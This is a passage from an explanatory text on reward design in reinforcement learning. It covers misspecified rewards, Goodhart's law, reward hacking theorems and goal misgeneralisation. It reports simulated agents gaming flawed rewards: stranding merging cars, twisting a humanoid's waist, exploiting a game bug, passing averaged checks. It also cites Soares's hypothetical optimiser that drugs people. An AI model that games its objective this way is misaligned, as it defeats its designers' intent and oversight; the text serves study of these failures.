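A reward can also include everything relevant but represent it badly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic with some self-driving cars, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained policies on each flawed reward, then scored them with the reward they had defined as true. They sort the flaws into three types.

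Misweighting occurs when an objective includes the right things in the wrong proportions. A traffic controller's objective might include both short journeys and gentle acceleration, which saves fuel, but give acceleration too little weight. Or suppose a robot carrying soup loses one point per second and ten points for a spill, and walking carefully takes twenty seconds longer. The robot then scores higher by rushing and spilling the soup, even though the designers penalised spills.

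An ontological error means using the wrong concept. Pan and colleagues wanted to shorten the average journey, but in one flawed reward they used average speed instead. If nine cars are on a highway and a tenth merges, all ten might slow to 25 metres per second. If the tenth car stops on the slip road forever, the others can drive at 30, and the average across all ten rises to 27. Some of the simulated policies did stop the merging cars, which raised the average speed but left those cars stuck. The tidying robot's designers make the same kind of mistake when they define "tidy" as a floor with nothing on it.

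A measurement has the wrong scope when it covers only part of the place or time that matters. A city that monitors traffic only on highways may push congestion into local streets. A robot whose score depends on a camera in the living room may move the clutter into the hall.

Five of the nine flawed rewards lowered the true reward, in some cases only with larger models. The five were one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine hand-built cases are too few to rank the errors by danger. A wrong concept can also be harmless. In the video game, the researchers rewarded a plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's own score. More capable models kept the plane alive longer, passed more checkpoints and still scored well. The categories also overlap. Pan and colleagues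 classify an epidemic reward that ignores political cost as a wrong concept, but it could equally count as an omission.

Some mistakes fit none of the three types, because the measurements are sound and only the formula that combines them is wrong. NVIDIA's tutorial *Exploring the RL problem* trains small simulated wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. Its reward multiplies the robot's forward speed by a number for how well the robot faces that direction. When the commanded direction is behind the robot, reversing makes both numbers negative, so their product is positive. The robots learned to drive backwards. NVIDIA remarks that this may be acceptable, but a person who read the formula would probably have expected the robots to turn round.

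### How researchers write rewards in practice

Designing a reward for driving is hard because the designer has to combine many considerations into one number. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for automated driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in detail, usually in correspondence with the researchers.

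At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. This included rewards for staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and in one paper a penalty for changing lanes. These often encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like the one for potentials.

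Knox and colleagues then compared how the rewards scored two cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten papers. Most people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher score, presumably because it had already collected reward for half the journey.

A stricter version of the check asks what collision risk would make driving score exactly as well as staying parked. If $p$ is the probability of a successful trip and $G$ the total score, the two are equal when

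$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Suppose a successful trip scores 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then score equally on average when the probability of a successful trip, $p$, is 5/6, or one crash for every five successful trips. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one collision every 55 kilometres.

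Knox and colleagues compared the published rewards with the crash records of American drivers. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even the strictest would have permitted a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. The drunk teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the collision rate for that age group by 37. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game and should not have to meet road standards. A trained car may also drive better than its reward requires. Still, a factor of 2,000 is large enough for the finding to hold even if the estimate is well off, and the researchers who designed the rewards presumably did not mean to permit such driving.

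The reward designers may have had a practical reason for setting the penalties low. An untrained car that loses a realistic number of points for every collision may learn to stay parked, because it can't yet drive well enough to do better. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they would rather start with a policy that already drives passably, or raise the penalty from a low value to its true one as the driving improves, so that the final reward matches the driving people want.

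The way the rewards were designed also helps explain the low penalties. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, looked at the result, and changed the weights or terms until the driving satisfied them. This probably catches the worst loopholes, and Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic ones in the papers. But it fits the reward to one algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, and nobody knows what the same reward will encourage if any of these changes. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

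Only one of the ten papers stated the reward function, the discount factor $\gamma$, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trial, which together define the problem the car had to solve. The conditions that end a trial can matter as much as the reward function. The simulated humanoid described earlier crawled on its hips once the researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell. A reader could not have predicted from the reward function alone whether it would crawl.

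Some designers deliberately specify only part of the behaviour they want. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page in the documentation of a driving simulator, says that the developers do not want to specify every aspect of good driving. They give a simple reward and expect a safe following distance to emerge from it, because the car in front could brake at any time. This agrees with the advice in standard textbooks, which Knox and colleagues endorse, to reward outcomes and leave the methods to the learner. A simple reward avoids the errors of shaping but makes the remaining numbers more important. If the penalty for a collision is too small, the car has less reason to keep its distance.

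### Checking a reward before training

Testing a reward by training a robot on it and watching what happens is slow and encourages the trial and error just described. Official performance measures don't help much either. California requires companies to report how many miles their automated cars drive per disengagement, which is when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that taking over often prevents a collision. A company with cautious safety drivers may therefore look worse by this measure but have fewer crashes.

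Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose to compare the reward with human judgement directly. A person who knows the task ranks some examples of behaviour from best to worst, and the reward function ranks the same examples by their scores. The researchers' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

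$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Their driving example uses the same scores as the one above: 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which has an expected score of 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a sensible person would stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

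The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, even though the single disagreement here is over whether a car should set out with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. A designer who saw only 0.67 might think the reward was mostly fine. She would learn much more from the list of disagreements.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience in reinforcement learning. The task was set in a small grid world where a simulated creature has to find food and water and avoid hunger. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one they thought would produce better behaviour. With the formulas alone, they chose correctly 65 per cent of the time on average, and more than half did no better than chance. With the coefficient, the average rose to 93 per cent, and participants found the work less demanding.

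The 65 per cent figure shows that even experienced people working on a toy problem often could not tell from a formula what it would encourage. The improvement is harder to carry over to robots. The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, used in place of an expert, so it was correct by construction. Participants chose between two finished rewards instead of writing one, and the study did not count the time a real expert would need to rank the examples. The coefficient can also only detect disagreements about behaviour that someone has included in the examples, so it cannot detect a disagreement about vases if no example contains one.

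*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), a doctoral thesis, surveys the available strategies for specifying rewards. It concludes that there is no universal solution and that designers need to choose tools for each application.

### Could anyone write the whole objective down?

Soares argues that nobody, however careful, can directly specify a valuable goal for a superintelligent system, meaning a machine far more capable than people. Most goals that are simple enough to write down leave out things people care about. A powerful optimiser searches for the highest score on what remains, and the highest scores tend to lie at extremes where the omitted things have gone badly wrong. Designers cannot protect themselves by checking the solutions they can imagine, because the system may find a different one. Soares cites the evolved circuit that turned out to be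 a radio as a small example of this.

Soares's main example is an earlier proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training a recogniser for positive human emotions, based on faces, voices and body language, and then building a machine to bring about as many of those emotions as possible. Soares objects that the machine could score highest by mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. The objective counts happy-looking figures regardless of their size or moral worth. Nobody would think to specify size or moral worth, because nearly all the happy-looking figures people have ever seen were other people. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

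The last step of the argument also assumes that human values are complex and fragile. "Fragile" means that an outcome could lose almost all its value if a single thing went wrong, for instance if people had too little freedom. Soares concludes that specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible", but he explicitly makes this conditional on the assumption, which he does not defend in the paper.

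Any formula for household work will be incomplete, as the vase and the driving rewards illustrate, but how much harm this causes depends on the robot. A robot vacuum cleaner has an objective that omits almost everything people value, yet it mostly does no harm because it is too weak, slow and close to the floor to do very much. A robot with arms that can open the medicine cupboard has many more ways to raise its score, and its designers would have to rule out more of them.

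Soares thinks designers cannot control a powerful optimiser by adding a penalty for each harm as they discover it. If the designers of a machine that maximises the number of happy faces require the faces to belong to real people, the machine may drug those people. If they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each rule blocks one method, and the machine switches to the closest one still allowed, because it is still maximising the same count.

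Something similar happens with ordinary robots, on a smaller scale. A penalty for touching the vase may send the robot over the jigsaw. Every new penalty also needs a weight, which is hard to get right, as the driving rewards show. A crash scored lower than staying parked under two of the nine, so their collision penalties were large enough to pass the simple test, yet both still permitted far more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause. But too large a penalty may leave the robot standing still.

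Designers can avoid choosing a weight by setting a limit that the robot may not exceed. Roy's thesis explores one way to do this, constrained optimisation, in which the algorithm looks for the best policy within stated limits. The physicists who kept the fusion controller away from certain coils did something similar. Limits and penalties are useful when designers know the harm and can measure it. Neither addresses a harm that nobody has thought of, so they answer Soares only for machines with fairly few possible harms.

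General rules are meant to cover the harms that nobody listed. The best-known are the Three Laws in Isaac Asimov's stories. As the blog post *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* summarises them, a robot must not allow a human to come to harm, must obey human orders, and must protect its own existence, with the earlier laws taking priority. In the stories, unforeseen loopholes in these laws repeatedly lead to bad results. Stories are not evidence about real machines, but there are two practical reasons to expect trouble with such rules.

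Putting Asimov's laws in a strict order of priority spares designers from choosing weights, but only by making the weight on harm infinite. Every car journey carries some risk of hurting someone, so a self-driving car that put the first law before any order would stay parked. Most people accept a small risk in exchange for getting to work, and a designer who wants the car to accept that risk too has to say how small it must be. That is the same calculation on which all nine driving rewards did so badly.

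The other difficulty is defining "harm". A learning algorithm needs a signal it can compute, so somebody has to turn harm into a measurement. That measurement is a proxy, and its definition of harm, the weight it gives each kind and the range of situations it covers may all differ from what people intend. A force sensor can detect that the robot has bumped into a child, but not that it has put her medicine in the wrong cupboard.

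## Why can a better learner make a small error in the objective worse?

People often use imperfect measures without much trouble. An exam is a fair measure of what students know as long as they prepare by learning the subject. If enough depends on the marks, some students will cheat and get higher marks without learning more. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams to explain Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

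Goodhart's law applies to a learning robot as it optimises a proxy objective. Raising the proxy score usually improves the robot's behaviour at first, because a clumsy robot can get better at both the proxy and the intended task. Past some point, a higher score means worse behaviour. The error in the proxy stays the same, but it does more harm once the robot is good enough to exploit it.

### Ten units of speed and clearance

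Suppose a delivery robot has 10 units to divide between speed, $s$, and clearance from people, $c$, so it can drive faster only by passing people more closely. The designers value both, and the first few units of either matter most. The true value is

$$V = \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{c}, \qquad c = 10 - s.$$

Delivery times are easy to record, so the designers reward the robot for speed alone.

| Speed (the proxy) | Clearance | True value |
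|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The robot starts at a speed of 2, which is too slow. Moving the first unit from clearance to speed raises the true value by 0.14. A weak learner that never gets past a speed of 5 ends up with the best possible behaviour, but only because it is weak. A stronger learner carries on to 10, where the robot brushes past everyone it meets and the true value is lower than at the start. The last unit of speed alone lowers the true value by 0.84, about six times the gain from the first. Speed is a good proxy for the true value between 2 and 5, so an engineer who had watched the robot only in that range would have trusted that proxy.

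### When the loss has no limit

The delivery robot's true value cannot fall below 3.16, because clearance cannot fall below zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when an incomplete objective can cause a loss of any size. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The proxy rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one. A shared constraint, like the 10 units, limits how much of all the attributes the world can hold at once, and each attribute has a minimum.

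Their first result is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest possible value. If any clearance were left, the robot could trade a little of it for speed and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

The second result concerns how bad this is. Write $U(x)$ for the true value of a state $x$, and $C(x) \le 0$ for the constraint. The theorem requires that for every level $u$, the set

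$$\{x : C(x) \le 0 \text{ and } U(x) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, however low, optimisation eventually drives the true value down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse holds too: without compactness, there is no such guarantee for every proxy. Diminishing returns are enough to make the set compact if value and cost both add up across attributes and every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of the shared resource.

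The floor matters a lot. If the true value were $\ln s + \ln c$ instead, an even split would be worth 3.22, a clearance of 0.1 would be worth about −0.01, and a clearance of 0.01 would be worth −2.30. Each further tenfold cut in clearance would lower the value by another 2.3, without limit. The square roots may suit a small robot that can at worst bump into someone's leg, while the logarithms may suit a heavy one that can kill.

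The theorem also depends on the shared resource. A robot that delivers faster because it plans better routes doesn't reduce anyone's clearance, and much real engineering progress is like this. But the theorem assumes that the robot keeps optimising after it has made every such improvement. Choosing better attributes to measure does not help either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a system that recommends online content, in which people valued four things equally and the proxy could include two. Optimising any pair eventually left people worse off than at the start.

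They offer two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, which works in the model but requires a real robot to preserve things that nobody has listed. The other is to let people change the proxy while the robot runs. The delivery robot's designers would reward speed while they lacked it most, and stop at 5, where one more unit of speed is worth the same as one more unit of the omitted attribute. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes, and doesn't hinder people who want to change its objective.

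### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a broader question, about any proxy that differs from the true reward. Two reward functions, with expected totals $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable relative to a given set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

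In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Opryshko and colleagues use a definition of reward hacking that describes one particular change of policy, while this definition requires only that such a change exist.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, its reward is hackable relative to the owner's values, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable. It still ignores the kitchen, but none of the eight possible combinations of rooms scores higher than another that the owner values more.

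That safety disappears if the robot is allowed to clean a room on some days and not others. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on 90 per cent of days. It scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. A second policy cleans only the attic, every day, so it scores 1 and is worth 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score by 0.1 but lowers the value to the owner by 0.9.

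Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on one never lowers the score on the other. They prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), this holds only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. A robot can learn nothing from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to write as the true reward.

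The reason is that total reward is linear. If $\eta^\pi$ lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps less, then

$$J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R.$$

Each reward is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. A robot that can vary its frequencies freely has a policy that produces this change, but a robot limited to a few separate policies may not. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different frequencies, some useful proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank all the policies as the true reward does. Their theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the designers still have to find it.

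Looking only at policies that score nearly as well as possible does not help, because that set still includes policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving it. The same is true of policies with almost no randomness.

A neural network's behaviour can usually change by very small amounts, so a learning robot is more like the cleaner with percentages than the one with eight options. The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, so it applies to a real robot by analogy. Engineers can get closer to the eight-option case by letting the robot choose from a short menu of fixed behaviours and checking whether the proxy and the true value rank each pair the same way. If the delivery robot has only the settings 2 and 5, speed and true value rank them the same way. Adding the setting 10 makes the proxy hackable.

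### Hackable does not mean harmful

Capping the delivery robot's speed at 5 makes it safe in practice, but the proxy is still hackable if the robot can vary its speed. Alternating between 1 and 5 gives an average speed of 3 and an average true value of 4.24. A steady 2.5 is slower but has a higher true value, 4.32, so the proxy and the true value rank these two behaviours differently. This hardly matters, because a robot that maximises speed under the cap will drive at a steady 5, which is also the best behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general objection that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not show whether the policy that training produces will be beneficial or harmful.

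Skalse and colleagues largely concede the point, calling their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts policies that training is very unlikely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot might in principle solve climate change and receive no reward for it. That would make its reward hackable under the definition, but it isn't a practical concern.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the robot's current behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. With a steady speed of 2 as the reference, the definition correctly distinguishes the two delivery robots. Maximising the proxy lowers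 the true reward from 4.24 to 3.16 without the cap, but raises it to 4.47 with the cap.

### Experiments with stronger learners

Pan and colleagues published the first systematic experiments on this question in 2022, using the nine flawed rewards described earlier. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

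Five of the rewards lowered the true reward as the policies became more capable, and in four of these the drop was sudden. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions. On the simulated highway, smaller networks let the merging car join the traffic, but networks above a certain size kept it on the slip road. The true reward probably fell so abruptly because there are few outcomes between merging and waiting forever. An engineer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had no warning of the drop.

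When the reward in the epidemic simulation ignored political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the researchers judged that acting so early would be politically unpopular. When more of the simulated population took tests, the policy had better information, but it scored about the same on the proxy and slightly lower on the true reward.

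A high correlation between proxy and true reward gave little protection against a fall in true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again at the highest proxy score. It was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. For the delivery robot, speed and true value are also perfectly correlated until speed reaches 5.

Some of the results depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. The insulin reward measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced that risk more but used more insulin. The researchers scored the result by its cost to a patient who has to pay for treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more. A patient with good insurance might well consider the larger network an improvement.

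The networks were also small. One that served as a trusted example in traffic had a single layer of four units. The researchers tested whether simple detectors could spot a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector in the paper's main results did badly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60 per cent chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

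Karwowski and colleagues later tested many more cases, but in much simpler worlds, such as small grids and randomly generated decision problems. They created proxies by blending the true reward with a second, random one, then optimised for each proxy more and more strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure estimates frequency better than nine hand-built examples can, but only for rewards made this way. Designers' mistakes are not random, and they may be smaller than those in a random blend or may fall exactly where a capable robot can exploit them.

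Their explanation for the turning point uses the same space of frequencies. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a step straight along the proxy also raises the true reward. But the possible frequencies fill a region with flat walls, and training eventually reaches one. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving along the wall, which may lower the true reward. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a speed of 2, a clearance of 4 and 4 units unused. Raising its speed to 6 uses the 4 spare units, leaves clearance unchanged and lifts the true value from 3.41 to 4.45. The robot has then reached a wall because its budget is used up, and every further unit of speed reduces clearance.

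Later work on robot control shows the same kind of exploitation but does not compare weaker and stronger learners. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk. He had borrowed a penalty on turning the waist from the settings for a robot that turns with its hips, so he removed it for rough terrain. The humanoid then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit on every step. It scored higher than a corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8 per cent of the time against 5.3 per cent).

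This closely resembles the result that attributes omitted from the objective end up at their minimum values. Bora shows that if the reward ignores a joint, and the rest of the objective favours turning it even slightly in one direction over its whole range, the best-scoring position is at the joint's limit. He fixed the problem by rewarding the robot for following a target waist angle. The harm was slight, and falling less often is an advantage. The Ant experiment by Opryshko and colleagues also varied the reward, not the learner's ability. A direct test would train robots of increasing ability on one flawed reward, ideally on real hardware, and look for the point where greater ability starts to make the behaviour worse.

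### How much competence is too much?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take the argument to its extreme by imagining two humanoid robots. One is controlled by an untrained network and will fall over and lie there. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward. It would do everything in its power to bring about whatever scored highest, and the result might look nothing like the present world. In their model, catastrophe requires competence, so random or simple behaviour is safe. This understates the danger of clumsy robots. Bora's humanoid weighs 69 kilograms, and a real machine of that weight could injure someone by falling on them.

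Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe reward must contain. The reward here judges only outcomes, not how the robot brings them about. In simplified notation,

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(v_{\text{safe}} \,\|\, v_{\text{arb}}).$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance a fully informed agent could have of bringing about any one outcome. The safety threshold is $v_{\text{safe}}$, and $v_{\text{arb}}$ is slightly above the value of optimising an arbitrary reward. $D$ measures how different two biased coins with probabilities $v_{\text{safe}}$ and $v_{\text{arb}}$ are. If $v_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5, $v_{\text{arb}}$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, $D$ is about 2.3 bits and the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits.

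That is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, because they define an outcome as a whole future history, and any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable. They suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a software agent that manages an energy grid. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas a person who knows that a broken vase is bad can guess about a broken cup. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value. The researchers argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but their argument depends on further assumptions about which outcomes are attainable together.

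They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, any information about people's preferences, however little, is enough for some proxy, with some limited amount of optimisation, to do better than an uninformed policy. For the delivery robot, any speed between 2 and 8 is better than the starting point. The proof shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but gives no practical way to find it.

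### Does training go that far?

Real training usually stops well short of the highest possible score, because engineers run out of time or the learner gets stuck. In about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never rose and then fell. They also designed a stopping rule that provably prevents the fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, presumably because guaranteeing no fall often means stopping earlier than necessary.

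Engineers who lack such a rule have to recognise the turning point by checking the robot's progress, and that check is another proxy. Bora's humanoid also practised lifting one leg, and the training program made the exercise harder whenever the average joint error stayed below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground. Its hip missed the target by 59 degrees, or about one radian, but averaging over the joints and the whole movement reduced the error to between 0.06 and 0.07 radians. The robot therefore passed every check, and the program raised the difficulty seven times. Even a well-chosen stopping point may not last, since someone who later trains a larger network for longer on the same reward can pass it without noticing.

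Another way to limit the damage is to keep the learned policy close to one that people already know and trust. If the delivery robot starts at a speed of 2 and may change it by at most 3 units, its speed rises only to 5. If it may change its speed by 8, the limit has no effect. Staying close works when the starting policy is decent and the limit is tight, but it also rules out good behaviour further from that policy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that every method that works by limiting capability has this drawback.

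Some researchers try to make the objective harder to exploit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, each sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that exploiting a quirk of one gains less. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward wherever the robot's value estimates disagree with each other or human raters disagree, and reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in simulation. The raters were also simulated, and the method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. The Lego example does not fit that assumption, because people would have agreed about the height of the brick's bottom face even though rewarding that height was the mistake.

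### Would a more capable robot understand what people meant?

A more capable robot might also be better at working out what its designers wanted, but this knowledge changes its behaviour only if its training rewards acting on it. A delivery robot that predicts people's reactions accurately could know that they dislike it passing at arm's length. But if it is scored only on speed, predicting that a pedestrian will jump aside gives it a reason to drive straight at her.

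In Pan and colleagues' video game, the larger networks that did well on the true reward did so because they flew more skilfully and survival happened to earn points, not because they had learned more about what the designers wanted. Even in this game, some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, so it survived without flying.

Extra capability can help more directly when it is used to improve the measure of success. Karwowski and colleagues cite experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained language models against a learned reward model. The true score still rose and then fell, but it fell less steeply when the reward model was larger and trained on more data.

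## Can a robot pursue the wrong goal when its objective was right?

In most of the failures described so far, training rewarded the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. If something else always accompanied the intended outcome during training, the robot may learn to pursue that instead. The tidying robot, for example, might keep filling the nearest cupboard. Designers cannot fix this by correcting the reward.

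### Several goals, one score

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a neural network controls a character in a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later placed it randomly, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

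By their definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it scores low in new conditions because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one used in training. To make "appears to" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the policy takes. Either it is heading for some goal, or it is following a fixed rule that has no goal. The policy misgeneralises if its reward is low and, on average,

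$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

The left side is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and the right side is its probability averaged over many possible fixed rules. In a small grid world, the researchers could calculate both. They found a 99.99 per cent probability that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to where the goal used to be, and about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck when they changed its starting point. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so people have to judge a real robot's competence in some other way.

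The character could learn the wrong goal because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned identical scores on every training level, so the learning algorithm would have made the same updates under either reward. The outcome then depends on which goal the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be a goal that relies on simpler features or offers reward more often. They also trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training data fits "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" equally well, so only the designers could know which was intended.

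A network can learn a wrong goal even if it matches the right one only imperfectly during training. In another game, the network earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. The keys were only a means of opening chests, and unlike in the earlier three-state example, nobody had rewarded the network for collecting them.

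Training can separate the intended goal from the wrong one if it includes situations in which they differ. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But if such situations are very rare, ordinary training may still leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose one room in a thousand has the proper cupboard far away, and a robot that always uses the nearest cupboard loses a point there. Its average loss is only 0.001 points, which may be too small for training to correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when a policy approximately maximises its average score, but not when it approximately minimises its largest expected shortfall from the best achievable score in any environment. In the example, that shortfall is one full point, however rare the room is. The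 paper's tests in grid worlds support the approach, though current methods did not always find such a policy. The approach also cannot help with a room that the designers left out of the possible training environments.

### Following a guide who is wrong

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce the problem, but *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that DeepMind had not designed. It came from earlier work on how an artificial agent can learn by watching another. In a simulated world, the learner had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert agent visited the spheres in that order in the same world. The reward correctly depended on the order of the visits, but the learner could earn it just as well by following the expert, and it learned to do that.

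After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The learner followed it, moving as competently as before, and collected negative reward. It could observe this reward but did not change course, presumably because following the expert had always worked during training. A robot that learned to fetch tools by following an experienced worker could go wrong in the same way if a trainee took over.

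### Copying a driver's actions without their causes

Policies that learn by imitation have a similar weakness, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person. One is trained on images that show the road and the dashboard, and the other on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the recorded driving accurately, but only the network trained without the dashboard drives well on the road.

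The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The light therefore predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the network that can see it learns to brake when it is on. When this network drives, it does not brake until the light comes on. Since the light only comes on when the car brakes, the car never brakes, even for a pedestrian in the road.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames. The driver brakes in 100 of them, and the light is on in 98 of those and in no others. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 998 frames, and the probability that the driver brakes given that the light is on is 1. But if someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would still brake only about 10 per cent of the time, because the light does not cause her to brake. De Haan and colleagues write the first probability as $p(A \mid X)$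 and the second as $p(A \mid do(X))$, where $A$ is the action and $do(X)$ means that somebody sets the observation $X$ from outside. A policy trained to copy recordings learns $p(A \mid X)$, but it needs $p(A \mid do(X))$ once its own actions start to determine what it sees.

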